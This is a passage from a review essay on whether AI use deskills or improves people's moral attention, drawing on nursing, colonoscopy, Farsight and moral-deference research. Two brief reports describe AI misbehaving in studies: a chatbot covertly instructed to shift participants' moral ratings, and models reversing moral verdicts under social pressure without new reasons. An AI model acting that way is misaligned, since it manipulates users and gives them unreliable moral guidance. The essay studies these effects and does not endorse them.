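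A Japanese hospital that installed AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms provides evidence over a longer period, from 2021 to 2023. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) analyzed 4,712 matched patients and found that detection didn't decline in the rooms without AI. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas improved even in those rooms, and the weaker ones stayed about the same. The study covers only one hospital, and its doctors might have improved anyway.

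*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, classes the loss of unaided skill as a "signal", Sánchez's term for a finding that rests on one study or a weak design. The nine studies he appraised include the Polish one but not the Norwegian one, which further weakens the case for a decline. The colonoscopy evidence so far justifies testing for deskilling in other fields, but not assuming it.

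### Would a loss in one task spread to others?

Even a proven decline in doctors' colonoscopy skills would be weak evidence of a decline in a nurse's ability to notice fear, unless losses spread from one ability to another. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) doubt that losses spread far. They think using AI can weaken learned skills but may have less effect on basic cognitive abilities, which seem very hard to change. They note that people who train on a memory or attention task get better at it, but rarely improve at other tasks. If practice doesn't improve basic abilities, they may not decline when people practice less.

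Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, are more worried. Calculators may have made people slower at mental arithmetic, but that is a narrow skill. People use language models for reasoning, writing, judgment and emotional support, often all in one day. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that these capacities depend on one another, so someone who becomes worse at critical thinking may also become worse at checking the AI.

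The two views are compatible if a person can lose many learned skills at once because she delegates many tasks at once. Moral attention probably includes both general abilities and learned skills. Following a conversation takes general attention, which may not decline. But nurses have to learn that a carer who asks the same question three times may be frightened, and they could lose that knowledge or never gain it. On this view, the risk depends on how many of her chances to practise a nurse delegates, and a test for decline should use cases like the ones she delegated.

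### What people report about themselves

Surveys are much more common than tests of unaided performance. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues asked 319 knowledge workers about their use of AI at work. Many reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used AI, especially if they were confident in it. Liu and colleagues rightly treat this as correlational evidence. The workers described how hard they thought while they had help, which doesn't show how well they would think without it. Reducing effort can also be sensible, as when people stop checking a tool's spelling.

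Scientific American reports a survey of American health-care workers in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI. These figures measure what clinicians expect, which might reflect changes they have noticed in themselves or colleagues, or news stories about the Polish study.

Some surveys of nurses cover both AI and ethics but don't test whether relying on AI weakens moral sensitivity. In *The moderating role of ethical awareness*, Atalla, El-Ashry and Mohamed (2024) surveyed 415 nurses at a hospital in Alexandria, Egypt. The nurses rated 12 statements about accountability, safety, transparency and justice in the use of AI, and scored an average of 44 out of 60. Those with higher scores also described themselves as more innovative at work. These ratings don't measure moral sensitivity in the usual sense, because a nurse can hold firm views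 about transparent algorithms and still overlook a frightened relative. The researchers also didn't compare nurses who used AI with nurses who didn't.

*Nurses' ethical leadership, artificial intelligence, and moral sensitivity activation* (2025) covers moral sensitivity, but its starting question is what shapes nurses' perception of AI. Moral sensitivity and perception of AI could be linked because morally sensitive nurses see AI differently, even if AI hasn't changed anyone's sensitivity.

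Research on managers has a similar gap. According to HR Dive (2026), a news site for personnel managers, Dirk Lindebaum of the University of Bath and colleagues argue that managers who outsource tasks such as generating ideas may become less able to develop moral insight. They call this "epistemic de-skilling" and think it is more likely when managers are short of time. The article reports no measurements of managers. Its figures come from a separate survey by the software company GoTo, in which 46% of Generation Z workers said that relying on AI had made them less intelligent. The claim about managers is therefore best treated as a hypothesis, much like Vallor's.

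### How much evidence concerns moral attention?

Very little of the research on technology and thinking deals with AI, let alone morality. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* gathered 937 papers, including 584 empirical ones, of which only 21 were about AI. Those 21 mostly relied on self-reports from adults and university students and focused on critical thinking and creativity. The reviewers finished searching for their initial papers in August 2025, so they will have missed more recent experiments. They also included only papers that documented or proposed harms, so the collection can't show whether harms outweigh benefits.

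AI researchers have hardly studied deskilling. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, ran a keyword search on the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none on the subject. The search may have missed papers that use other words, and psychologists and doctors usually publish elsewhere. But the companies that build AI systems follow these conferences closely.

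The closest evidence to a direct test is about moral judgment. Lyu and colleagues found that people's verdicts on dilemmas still differed two weeks after they had talked to chatbots with opposing moral theories. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports another lasting change. Participants rated how immoral an event was from 1 to 9, then discussed it with a chatbot instructed to raise ratings below 5 and lower ratings above 5 without telling them. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway when people rate something twice, so measuring the size of the effect requires a comparison with people whom no chatbot tried to persuade.

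These effects carried over, but they came from chatbots that argued for a position on moral problems the researchers supplied. A participant might even have noticed more afterwards, because the chatbot had instructions to raise foreseeable harms and neglected alternatives. Neither study shows what happens when someone lets an AI system do her casework for months and then has to find the moral problem herself.

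### The missing experiment

A hospital that is about to introduce software for drafting discharge plans could find out:

1. Before the software arrives, every nurse takes a test without AI, using realistic patient records.
2. The hospital randomly assigns half of the nurses to work from AI drafts for six months. The other half write their own plans for the same number and mix of patients.
3. All the nurses then take a second test without AI, using new records. Half of these contain a moral issue that nobody points out, such as a husband too exhausted to cope. The others are decoys, such as a husband who asks the same question three times because he is hard of hearing.
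4. Raters who don't know which nurses used the software score the answers.
5. Everyone works without the software for a few months and takes a third test, to see whether any lost ability returns.

The question should be open and shouldn't mention ethics, such as "What would you do before this patient goes home?" Giving the nurses full records ensures that the software hasn't already selected what they see. The decoys let researchers use signal detection theory to separate a loss of discernment from a reluctance to speak up. Half of the nurses should get one set of records first and half the other, so that a harder set isn't mistaken for a decline.

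The colonoscopy and chatbot studies suggest two additions. The researchers should measure how long each nurse spends on each record, to tell whether she hurried, and plant some clinical errors, such as a wrong dose. If nurses who used the software miss more wrong doses as well as more frightened husbands, they have probably become less careful in general. If they miss more frightened husbands but no more wrong doses, their moral attention in particular has declined.

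Another group of nurses could use software that prompts them to say what they have noticed before it offers a draft, since some AI tools may train people to notice more.

### How many nurses would it take?

Suppose the researchers want to detect a Cohen's d of 0.3. If nurses normally find 12 of 20 hidden issues, with a standard deviation of 4, this means a drop to 10.8. They accept the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and want 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The number of nurses in each group is then approximately:

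n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² = 15.68 ÷ 0.09 ≈ 175

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because d is squared, detecting smaller effects takes far more people. Detecting an effect of 0.2, the size Liu and colleagues found in their second experiment, would take about 392 nurses per group.

In practice, 175 nurses per group would probably be too few. Nurses on the same ward share software, managers and habits, so it may be easier to assign whole wards than individuals. If each ward has ten nurses and differences between wards account for 5% of the variation in scores, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, to 254 per group. If a fifth of the nurses leave before the second test, the hospital has to start with about 318 per group. It should also compare the first scores of those who leave and those who stay, in case the most sensitive nurses are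 more likely to resign. If nurses' scores on the two tests correlate at 0.5, adjusting for the first score reduces the number needed by about a quarter, to roughly 240 per group.

One hospital may not have that many nurses who plan discharges, so several hospitals would have to take part. Hospitals often introduce software a few wards at a time, and they could draw lots to decide which wards wait six months.

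A difference near zero would also be informative. With the equivalent of 175 independent nurses per group, the margin of error on d is about ±0.21, so such a result would make a decline much larger than 0.2 unlikely, at least for experienced nurses over six months. Trainees who have never written a plan themselves would need a separate, longer study.

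## Can AI help people notice more?

After six months, the nurses who used the discharge software in the experiment might instead find more hidden issues on their own than they did before. Vallor's idea of upskilling allows for this, and there is a good argument for expecting it. People develop skills through feedback, and someone who overlooks a frightened relative usually gets none. Few colleagues have time to check a nurse's work closely, but an AI system that had read the night staff's notes could tell her, an hour after she signed a plan, that she had missed the husband's exhaustion and why it mattered. After twenty such corrections, she might start looking for exhausted relatives herself.

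Gorichanaz argues that designers could create products that help users cultivate virtues, and thinks this often requires "only a slight shift of focus" in existing research. A tool for software developers provides the best evidence that a product can improve what people notice when they aren't using it.

### A tool that shows developers possible harms

*Farsight* (2024) describes a tool of the same name for people who build applications with language models. If a teacher is building an application that gives feedback on students' essays, Farsight shows her news reports about similar systems that went wrong. It then draws a branching diagram of possible uses, the people each use would affect, and the ways it might harm them. For example, students may feel that they no longer get personal feedback from their teacher. She can edit or delete anything, and some boxes in the diagram contain only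 a hint, such as "increased labor?", for her to complete.

The researchers recruited 42 people at Google, half of them software engineers. Each person first spent up to ten minutes listing, without help, whom an AI email summariser might harm and how. Next they considered the possible harms of a toxic text detector, using one of three aids: Farsight, a simpler version called Farsight Lite, or a written guide with questions about stakeholders and a list of 20 kinds of harm. Finally, they listed the possible harms of an article summariser, again without help.

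| Aid used in between | Average change in harms listed without help |
|---|---|
| Farsight | +2.42 |
| Farsight Lite | +3.00 |
| Written guide | −0.14 |

The people with the written guide had as much practice, so practice alone probably doesn't explain the gains. The researchers tested whether each group changed, but not whether the groups differed from each other, and each group had only 14 people. Still, this is a beneficial carry-over effect, and the gap between the AI tools and the guide is large.

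It is harder to say whether these people had become more perceptive. Someone may also write a longer list because they have become more willing to include doubtful harms (a lower criterion, c, in signal detection theory). Seven raters scored how likely and how severe each harm was, and the averages didn't change significantly, which suggests that people weren't padding their lists. But the raters barely agreed (a weighted kappa of 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). For example, when one participant suggested that a wrong summary might damage a journalist's reputation, three raters scored its likelihood as 1, 3 and 4 out of 4.

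Recordings of participants thinking aloud provide better evidence of a change in attention. At first, most participants began by considering technical failures, such as an inaccurate summary. Afterwards, more began by considering who would use the product and for what. Farsight users were especially likely to consider people who would never use it, such as someone mentioned in the text. In Schuster and Lazar's terms, they were attending to different things. Participants who used the written guide showed similar, though mostly smaller, changes.

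However, the researchers told everyone to look for harms and tested them right after they used the tool. One participant said, "I have never envisioned harm before." This participant may have become better at finding harms when asked but still not think to look for them at work. In a stricter test, researchers would ask people to build something weeks later and count the harms they raised unprompted.

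Noticing more also has a downside if people can't act on what they notice. One participant felt anxious and disappointed after seeing possible misuses that nobody could easily prevent, a reaction close to moral distress. Another warned that people have "an empathy quota" and that awareness without remedies might displace more useful efforts. The researchers later added links to safety resources.

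### Newer tools, weaker tests

Several similar tools have appeared since, but their evaluations mostly measure what people produce while they have the tool. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) ran ten workshops in which 54 people discussed the possible effects of an AI system. Half the teams had an AI assistant. Teams discussing a chatbot companion produced 48% more ideas with the assistant, but that total includes benefits and remedies as well as risks. Counting only risks, they listed 96 with the assistant and 80 without it. Teams discussing a system that helps allocate kidneys for transplant listed 46 risks with the assistant and 42 without it.

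These differences come from comparisons with only three teams on each side for the chatbot and two on each side for the kidney system, so one talkative team could account for much of them. The assistant also wrote up to a quarter of the ideas itself, so it could have supplied all 16 extra chatbot risks rather than helped people see them. Govers and colleagues found that the risks people thought of were more often about society and the long term, while the assistant's were mostly about what the model could or couldn't do.

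*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a tool that matches a new product with some of 2,034 past AI incidents. Twenty-one people diagrammed their plans for assessing a product's risks, used the tool, and then revised the plans if they wished. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 scales, including completeness and confidence. But they were rating their own work on the same product, and nobody revised a plan without the tool, so the higher ratings may at least partly reflect the extra time they spent.

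In the pilot study *AI Use Conditions and Perspective Diversity in Ethical Decision-Making*, Choi (2026) asked 29 people what a company should do about a defect it had hidden from customers. The nine who had to consult an AI system considered an average of 2.30 distinct perspectives, compared with 0.87 among the ten who weren't allowed to. Most people in both groups concluded that the company should tell its customers. But Choi recruited the groups separately instead of assigning people at random, and counted legal and technical perspectives as well as ethical ones. Those who consulted the AI system may also have just repeated perspectives it had listed.

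Ten more people in Choi's study could use AI if they wanted to. Of the seven who described what they had done, six hadn't used it, and the group's average was also 0.87. This points to a problem with any assistant that waits for a question, because people who haven't noticed that there is anything to ask about won't ask. A tool for moral attention may have to interrupt people when they see no reason for it, but the people who helped Govers and colleagues design their assistant called one that offered ideas uninvited intrusive and patronising.

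### A discussion with three artificial students

In *Ethics Training Agents*, Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026) tried to teach ethical sensitivity through discussion. They put 45 science and engineering undergraduates in 15 groups of three. Each group held a text chat about a contact lens that records everything its wearer sees. Three AI participants, all running on GPT-4o, joined the chat, and a fourth AI agent chaired it. The three AI participants played a social welfare student concerned with marginalized people, a philosophy student concerned with duties, and an engineering student concerned with what was practical.

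The discussion had four stages, adapted from an existing game for human teams:

1. The group lists everyone the technology might affect, including people who don't use it.
2. Each participant writes one or two reviews of the product from the viewpoint of an assigned stakeholder.
3. The group picks out the most serious problems.
4. The group proposes solutions.

Before each stage, the students had two minutes to think alone. Scores on a questionnaire rose sharply between the start and end of the session, with a Cohen's d of 1.43 for awareness of ethical issues and 1.28 for reasoning about consequences. Students gave plausible explanations for the rise. One had thought "everyone indirectly affected" was a good enough answer until an AI participant mentioned a pedestrian walking down the street. Another said they had begun unconsciously checking whether each solution would satisfy the welfare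 student, who kept bringing up marginalised people. If that habit lasted, the student would have learned moral attention from an AI system.

The scores are weak evidence that the students learned to notice more. Students rated statements such as "I am aware that product design can unintentionally disadvantage certain groups", and almost anyone would agree more strongly after an hour discussing that subject, even if they had become no better at spotting a disadvantaged group in their next project. Seo and colleagues didn't test the students on a new technology or at a later date.

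They also had no control group, so the game might have worked just as well without AI. They explain that a fair comparison is difficult, because removing the AI participants leaves a group of three, and replacing them with people changes more than the presence of AI. A teacher deciding whether to run the game with AI would still want to see a comparison, even if it had to be interpreted cautiously.

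In the discussions, students addressed 59 of their 74 questions to the AI participants, or about 80%, compared with the 60% expected by chance. They said that questioning a machine was easier because it couldn't take offence. But they rated their human peers' contributions higher, partly because the AI participants agreed with nearly everything. Asking a person an awkward question and watching how they react is practice in moral attention, and these students may have had less of that practice than a group without AI would have.

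### Moral sensitivity can be taught

The case for upskilling depends on adults being able to learn moral sensitivity, and courses for nurses suggest that they can. Abuadas, Albikawi and Rayani (2025), in *The impact of an AI-focused ethics education program*, randomly assigned 115 nursing students to a course on the ethics of AI or to no course. Afterwards, the students who took the course averaged 74.33 on a moral sensitivity scale, compared with 60.26 for those who didn't, a Cohen's d of about 0.53. The students who took the course also became more eager to use AI.

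The course by Abuadas and colleagues was about AI, so it doesn't show that using AI makes anyone more morally sensitive. Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice Education*, combined studies of AI-assisted teaching and found that it raised ethical awareness and decision-making by half a standard deviation. But they list the Abuadas course as "AI-assisted ethics education", although the study's abstract describes AI as the subject and doesn't mention it as a teaching method. That makes the combined figure unreliable evidence that AI can teach ethics.

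Some ways of teaching ethical sensitivity seem to work better than others. According to *A systematic review of educational interventions to enhance ethical sensitivity*, students who interviewed people playing patients, then discussed the interviews and got feedback, improved more than students who analysed written cases. In another study, students who watched videos before class and then worked through cases in groups did no better than a control group. An AI system could play a patient at any hour, which might make the more successful method cheaper. Researchers could test whether students would learn as much from it as from a person.

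### Does delegation free attention?

AI might also help people notice more without teaching them anything, by taking over work that keeps them from paying attention. The best-studied example is the AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the medical notes. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that note-taking fell from 36.3% to 11.2% of the time in simulated visits, which would free about five minutes of a 20-minute visit.

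*Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* followed 263 doctors and other clinicians in six American health systems. After 30 days with an AI scribe, the share with burnout had fallen from 51.9% to 38.8%. Clinicians also reported that they could focus better on their patients. This last result is the most relevant, but it is self-reported, and the study didn't randomly assign anyone to use a scribe. Clinicians who had just stopped typing through every appointment would naturally feel more attentive, and many probably were, but the study doesn't show whether they noticed more.

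Other research doesn't measure attention. *Impact of artificial intelligence on electronic health record-related burnouts among healthcare professionals* describes a Stanford study that measured a scribe's usability and its effects on workload and burnout. The Stanford researchers called for more objective measures. Even a randomised trial couldn't show whether a scribe helps clinicians notice more if it recorded only time and burnout. Researchers would also need to ask patients after each visit what had worried them most, and then check whether the clinician knew.

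An AI scribe could lead a doctor to notice more or less. A doctor who isn't typing can see a patient hesitate before saying that everything is fine at home. But writing the note used to make her decide what had mattered in the conversation, and the scribe now makes the first selection. The time saved may also go to other patients. In the study of 263 clinicians, urgent access to care improved too, so some of the time may have gone to extra appointments, which help the people who get them but don't give anyone longer with the doctor.

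*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* gives a philosophical basis for the hope that delegation frees attention. It treats practical judgment as a finite resource. A targeting system may correctly identify enemy soldiers but miss the features of a scene that make it doubtful whether anyone should attack them. On this view, a good officer sees such features without working through rules. If the officer's judgment is limited, it makes sense to leave routine identification to the machine and save that judgment for deciding whether to attack.

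Whether AI helps people notice more depends largely on whether using their judgment less keeps them fresh or makes them less skilled. Both could happen over different periods. Delegating the morning's easy cases might leave a nurse fresher for a hard one that afternoon, but doing so for a year might make her worse at hard cases. The scribe studies cover only the short run. The philosophical argument also rests on the assumption that users already have good character and well-developed judgment, so it is less reassuring about trainees.

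### Designing for attention

Researchers have suggested several features that might keep an AI tool from replacing its user's attention, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Judging before seeing the AI's answer made the veterinary radiologists' judgments more independent of it, but there is little evidence beyond people's preferences that thinking first also helps them notice more. One participant in the workshops run by Govers and colleagues said that nobody in the team wanted to use the assistant "until we'd come up with our own ideas first". Another said that teammates became less critical of it when time was short. Seo and colleagues included time to think alone in every stage, but didn't compare this with going straight to the discussion.

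Asking who is affected has the best support as a way to improve noticing, although the Farsight experiment complicates the case for it. Everyone in the experiment had to say who would be harmed, even before using any tool, and the written guide had extensive questions about stakeholders but didn't lead people to list more of them. Seeing specific people in a specific situation seems to have made the difference. A discharge system that asks "Who else does this plan affect?" may therefore help less than one that first shows the nurse a few examples from other cases, such as a neighbour who has the only spare key, and then asks about this patient.

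Those examples need to come from real experience where possible. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) presents a system of AI agents that play different stakeholders, and warns that the agents may produce caricatures of marginalised people. It recommends using the agents only to start people thinking, not as a substitute for asking the people concerned.

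The case for showing users the original material, such as the full record or the patient herself, rests almost entirely on argument rather than evidence. A nurse who has access to the full record but doesn't open it still relies on what was selected for her. The nursing students learned more from interviews than from written cases, which is some indirect support for meeting the patient. However, they also had discussions and feedback, which may explain some of the difference.

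The case for regularly working without AI is also based mainly on what is known about practice. None of the colonoscopy studies compared doctors who sometimes worked unaided with doctors who always used AI, so they don't test whether this helps.

All these features use up some of the time the software was meant to save, though not necessarily much. Suppose a nurse writes 30 discharge plans a week, and each takes 20 minutes alone or 8 minutes with an AI draft. The software saves her six hours. If she writes three randomly chosen plans herself, she spends an extra 36 minutes and keeps 90% of the saving. The system could then show her, as feedback, what it would have flagged in those three cases. It is unknown whether three plans a week would be enough to maintain the skill, or to build it in a trainee.

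## If the AI notices what matters, does the user need to?

A nurse who writes three discharge plans a week by hand spends an extra 36 minutes keeping up a skill, and she might reasonably ask why she still needs it. Few sailors can still steer by the stars, and this does little harm because satellite navigation works better. If an AI system notices frightened husbands more reliably than she does, perhaps she could lose her own ability to notice them with as little harm. That depends on how good AI systems are at noticing them, and on whether noticing matters only for its results.

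### Can AI models pick out what matters?

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy et al., 2025) compared six AI models with people on two sets of twelve moral cases. The first set came from published research, which usually leaves out irrelevant details and uses words such as "steal" or "lie" that point to the moral issue. The second set was new and full of distractions. In one case, a volunteer called Ethan checks whether a house would suit a rescue cat. The day is warm, a train passes, dogs bark and boxes cover the floor. An attentive reader will worry about the family's three children, who are thin, wear threadbare clothes and try to hug Ethan. He reports that the home won't do for a cat, and when he tells his boss what he saw, she tells him to keep it to himself.

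The models and the people each listed up to five morally relevant features of a case. In each experiment, nearly 600 members of the public then judged pairs of answers, choosing the one that better identified what mattered. The table shows the approximate chance, calculated from these results, that a judge would prefer the model's answer to a layperson's.

| Model | Published cases | New cases with irrelevant detail |
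|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Three models did slightly worse than people on the new cases. The comparison favored people, because the researchers picked the best of several human answers to each case but used each model's first answer. The new cases were also unfamiliar as well as noisy, and the models may have done better on the published cases partly because those were in their training data.

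What the judges themselves noticed also limits the results. A judge who overlooked the children would have given little credit to an answer that mentioned them. This might help explain why professional philosophers scored no better than laypeople.

All six models are now well out of date. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer ones: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20, GLM 5.1, Qwen 3.6 Plus, Nemotron 3 Super and Gemma 4 31B. Each model listed the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases, then did so again after the researchers had added irrelevant details, an unrelated anecdote or an old chat history. Software scored how similar the two lists were in meaning. The models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, while lists for two unrelated cases typically scored about 0.61. A much smaller and older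 model sometimes scored that low, so the test can detect failures.

This is encouraging, but a stable list isn't necessarily a good one. A model that overlooked the same thing both times would still score well. The average can also hide a serious omission. Suppose a model lists ten features of the discharge case, and nine of them reappear in the noisy version with a similarity of 0.86. The tenth, the husband's fear, is missing, and its closest match scores 0.60. The average falls only from 0.86 to 0.83.

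Both studies also told the models to look for moral features, much as the dental students knew their test was about ethics. A system that drafts discharge plans may get no such instruction. A stricter test would ask it for a plan and check whether the plan mentions the husband. Still, when asked, current models can probably find most of the moral features that somebody has written down.

### When the wording changes the verdict

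Models' moral verdicts seem less stable than their lists of features. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 and small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models by putting short texts, such as a description of a foul smell or a pleasant picnic, before moral questions. When one of two actions was clearly right, unpleasant texts made a small Llama model 30 percentage points less likely to choose it, on average. But on these questions, unpleasant texts never did more than about 9 points worse than neutral ones, so at least two-thirds of that drop came from adding any text at all. The text's content mattered much more when models judged other people's everyday behaviour. A small Gemma model was 53 points more likely to call an action wrong after an unpleasant text than after a neutral one.

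In 2026, Kilov and colleagues found that the same texts barely changed which features the newer models listed. Perhaps the texts distract larger models less, or perhaps a model can keep listing the right features while its verdict changes.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B on 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Trivial edits to the posts changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as would be expected from asking again. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%. The instructions mattered even more, and a model reached the same verdict under all three alternative sets of instructions only 35.7% of the time. Some of these changes were small, such as from "the other person is at fault" to "nobody is at fault".

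Social pressure can also change a model's verdicts. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) told nine older models, including GPT-4o, that experts or most people favoured a particular answer. On factual questions, the models were more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one. On moral questions, they were about equally likely to give up either, which Kim and Flanigan call "directional blindness".

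That label may be too strong. The moral questions had two options, and before any pressure the models agreed with the benchmark's answers 50% of the time, no better than chance. If a model's answers are unrelated to the benchmark's, there is no reason to expect pressure towards the benchmark's answer to affect them differently from pressure away from it. It is more worrying that strong pressure reversed about 37% of the models' moral answers without offering any new reasons.

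Newer models still have related problems. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, on twenty dilemmas. A consistent judge who says yes to "do you approve?" should say no to "do you oppose?" Every model failed this kind of consistency in some way. With its reasoning turned off, GPT-5.6-Luna tended to favour answering yes, whichever verdict that implied, with a bias of 0.42 out of a maximum of 1.

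But the models did much better when they could answer in their own words. They committed to a course of action 97.5% of the time, and their choices matched well with their numerical ratings of the same options (a median correlation of 0.87). So a nurse would probably do better to ask "What should I do about her husband?" than "Is it all right to send her home?"

A deeper worry is that models only imitate moral reasoning. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) finds that large models often overreact to particular words but stay rigid where people's judgments shift a lot, and attributes this to shallow alignment with surface values. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes Haas and colleagues' distinction between moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, and moral competence, which is producing them for the right reasons. Drivers can rely on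 a satnav that doesn't understand roads, but a model that has learned only the surface of moral reasoning is more likely to fail in an unfamiliar situation, which gives users a practical reason for caution.

Today's models are therefore not yet as reliable at noticing what matters morally as a satnav is at giving directions. But they are improving quickly, so we should also ask what would follow if they became very reliable.

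### Google Morals

In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, the philosopher Robert Howell (2012) writes that he relies on Google Maps to get around New York and sees nothing wrong with that. He then imagines Google Morals, an app that answers moral questions. Someone who wonders whether the pleasure of a steak justifies an animal's suffering can look up the answer. Howell thinks there is something wrong with relying on this app, even if moral questions have objective answers and the app gives the right ones, and he tries to work out what it is.

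Howell finds several obvious explanations of why moral deference seems wrong to be inadequate. Moral experts may be hard to identify, but people also defer to scientists whose record they can't check. An expert might lie, but deferring still seems wrong even if a future brain scanner could reveal what the expert really believes. People disagree about morality, but it seems even worse to need an expert's word that torturing people for fun is wrong, which hardly anyone disputes. Howell also imagines losing his memory. He should happily accept his former self's word for his wife's name, but if he learned that he used to think abortion was wrong, it would be odd to adopt that belief just because he once held it.

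Howell accepts that people should sometimes defer. Young children have to, sociopaths often should, and an ordinary adult may almost always be right to defer if she would otherwise risk acting wrongly. He thinks the shortfall is in the person rather than the act. Her need to defer may reveal a fault she already has, and deferring may also create one.

Suppose the hospital's AI system correctly tells the nurse that she shouldn't send the 84-year-old woman home until someone has arranged help at night. The nurse believes this only because the system said so, and she books a carer. On Howell's account, she has probably done the right thing, but it would have been better if she had seen for herself why it was right.

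Now suppose the system says only that the husband is frightened and hasn't slept for a week. The nurse relies on it for these facts but draws the moral conclusion herself. Howell calls reliance on someone else's factual knowledge "empirical" deference and finds it much less troubling. He also counts a belief as deferential only if another person's belief sustains it. If the system's advice makes the nurse see how badly the couple would cope, she is no longer deferring.

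An AI that notices things for people therefore avoids much of what seems wrong with one that judges for them. It can also help where Google Morals can't, because a nurse who hasn't noticed a problem won't know to ask about it.

### Knowing what to do without understanding why

In *Moral Testimony*, the philosopher Alison Hills (2013) discusses several explanations of what might be wrong with taking someone's word on a moral question. One is that people should try to gain and use moral understanding of their own. On her view, testimony can tell someone what is right without giving her this understanding. The understanding consists of several abilities, which *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, a critic's paper, lists as giving and following moral explanations and drawing moral conclusions. Hills describes a virtuous person as "her own moral compass" (quoted in *Becoming One's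 Own Moral Compass*), whereas someone who relies on testimony only has access to one.

The nurse who booked the carer on the system's advice illustrates Hills's point. When the husband asks why a stranger has to spend the night in his house, she can't give him a good answer. Then his daughter offers to move in for a month. A nurse who understood why the system recommended a carer would see that the couple may no longer need one, but this nurse has to ask the system again.

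If the system is always available and always right, asking again takes the nurse only a few seconds. The practical value of understanding therefore shrinks as AI improves, and Hills's argument has to rest more on the kind of person the nurse becomes. The system could also explain its advice, which might give her the understanding she lacks, but only if she used the explanation. In the bridge experiment by Krügel and colleagues, people followed recommendations about as often whether or not they came with reasons.

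*testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a philosophy blog post, accepts that testimony provides at best knowledge, not understanding, but denies that people would do better to ignore reliable testimony. This seems right, because if the nurse disregards correct advice about the husband, she doesn't understand his situation any better and he gets no help.

*Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* defends the simpler view that moral understanding is just the ability to know right from wrong. It also objects that Hills neglects the importance of first-hand experience. For example, a nurse who has looked after her own dying father may understand the husband's exhaustion in a way no explanation could convey. If so, even a system that explained everything perfectly couldn't fully replace time spent with patients and their families.

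### The case for deferring

In *Moral Deference*, the philosopher David Enoch defends deference more strongly. He argues that, all else being equal, people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, so deferring to a more reliable judge can be permissible, even admirable, and sometimes morally required.

Suppose the nurse makes the right decision in 80% of difficult discharges and the AI system does so in 95%. If she always defers, about 15 more patients in every hundred get the right decision. If she insists on deciding for herself because she wants to rely on her own moral judgment, those 15 patients get the wrong decision for the sake of her moral development. In the husband's case, Enoch's argument seems decisive about what she should do that evening.

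Enoch's principle is less decisive about how she should work for the next ten years. Its condition that "all else is equal" may hold for a single decision, but if years of deferring make her less able to judge, she will be more likely to do wrong whenever she has to decide alone. The principle would then count in favour of some practice at judging for herself. It also requires that the other judge be more reliable, which someone has to establish.

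### A friend who needs reminding

Hills and Enoch's disagreement is mostly about moral judgments. Schuster and Lazar's argument is about attention itself, and it applies even if the system is always right. They imagine a recommender system that directs people's attention to the right things, and to the right degree. One user reads his depressed friend's posts only because the system shows them to him, and he wouldn't attend to her at all without it. Schuster and Lazar think he still falls short as a friend, because he isn't attending to her for moral reasons of his own.

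They add that friendship requires only fairly robust attention, not perfect attention, because people are "cognitively and morally frail" and often neglect those they love even in favourable circumstances. Someone who all but forgets his friend when she disappears from his feed falls short, and the longer this goes on, the worse it gets, until he isn't really her friend.

Schuster and Lazar do not object to every prompt. The fault in their example is that only the prompt connects the man to his friend. Another man might use social media to keep up with a friend because he cares about her, and if her posts stopped, he would presumably wonder why. A birthday reminder is similar, since a man who puts his sister's birthday in his calendar has already thought about her. And someone who finds faces hard to read, and uses software to help because he wants to understand his friends, seems a better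 friend than someone who reads faces easily but never looks.

If the system is perfectly reliable, however, her posts never disappear and he never forgets her. What, then, has she lost? Another of their examples suggests an answer. A woman is depressed but would rather not talk about it. One friend notices and tactfully pretends not to, while another doesn't notice at all. They behave the same way, but only the first is being a good friend, because noticing such things is part of friendship. If the second friend's phone told him about her depression, he might behave just as tactfully, but she would probably be hurt to learn that he needed to be told.

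This won't persuade readers who think attention matters only for its results, unless they count her hurt as one of those results. But most people who imagine themselves in her place would probably feel that something was missing.

### Which reasons for keeping the skill survive?

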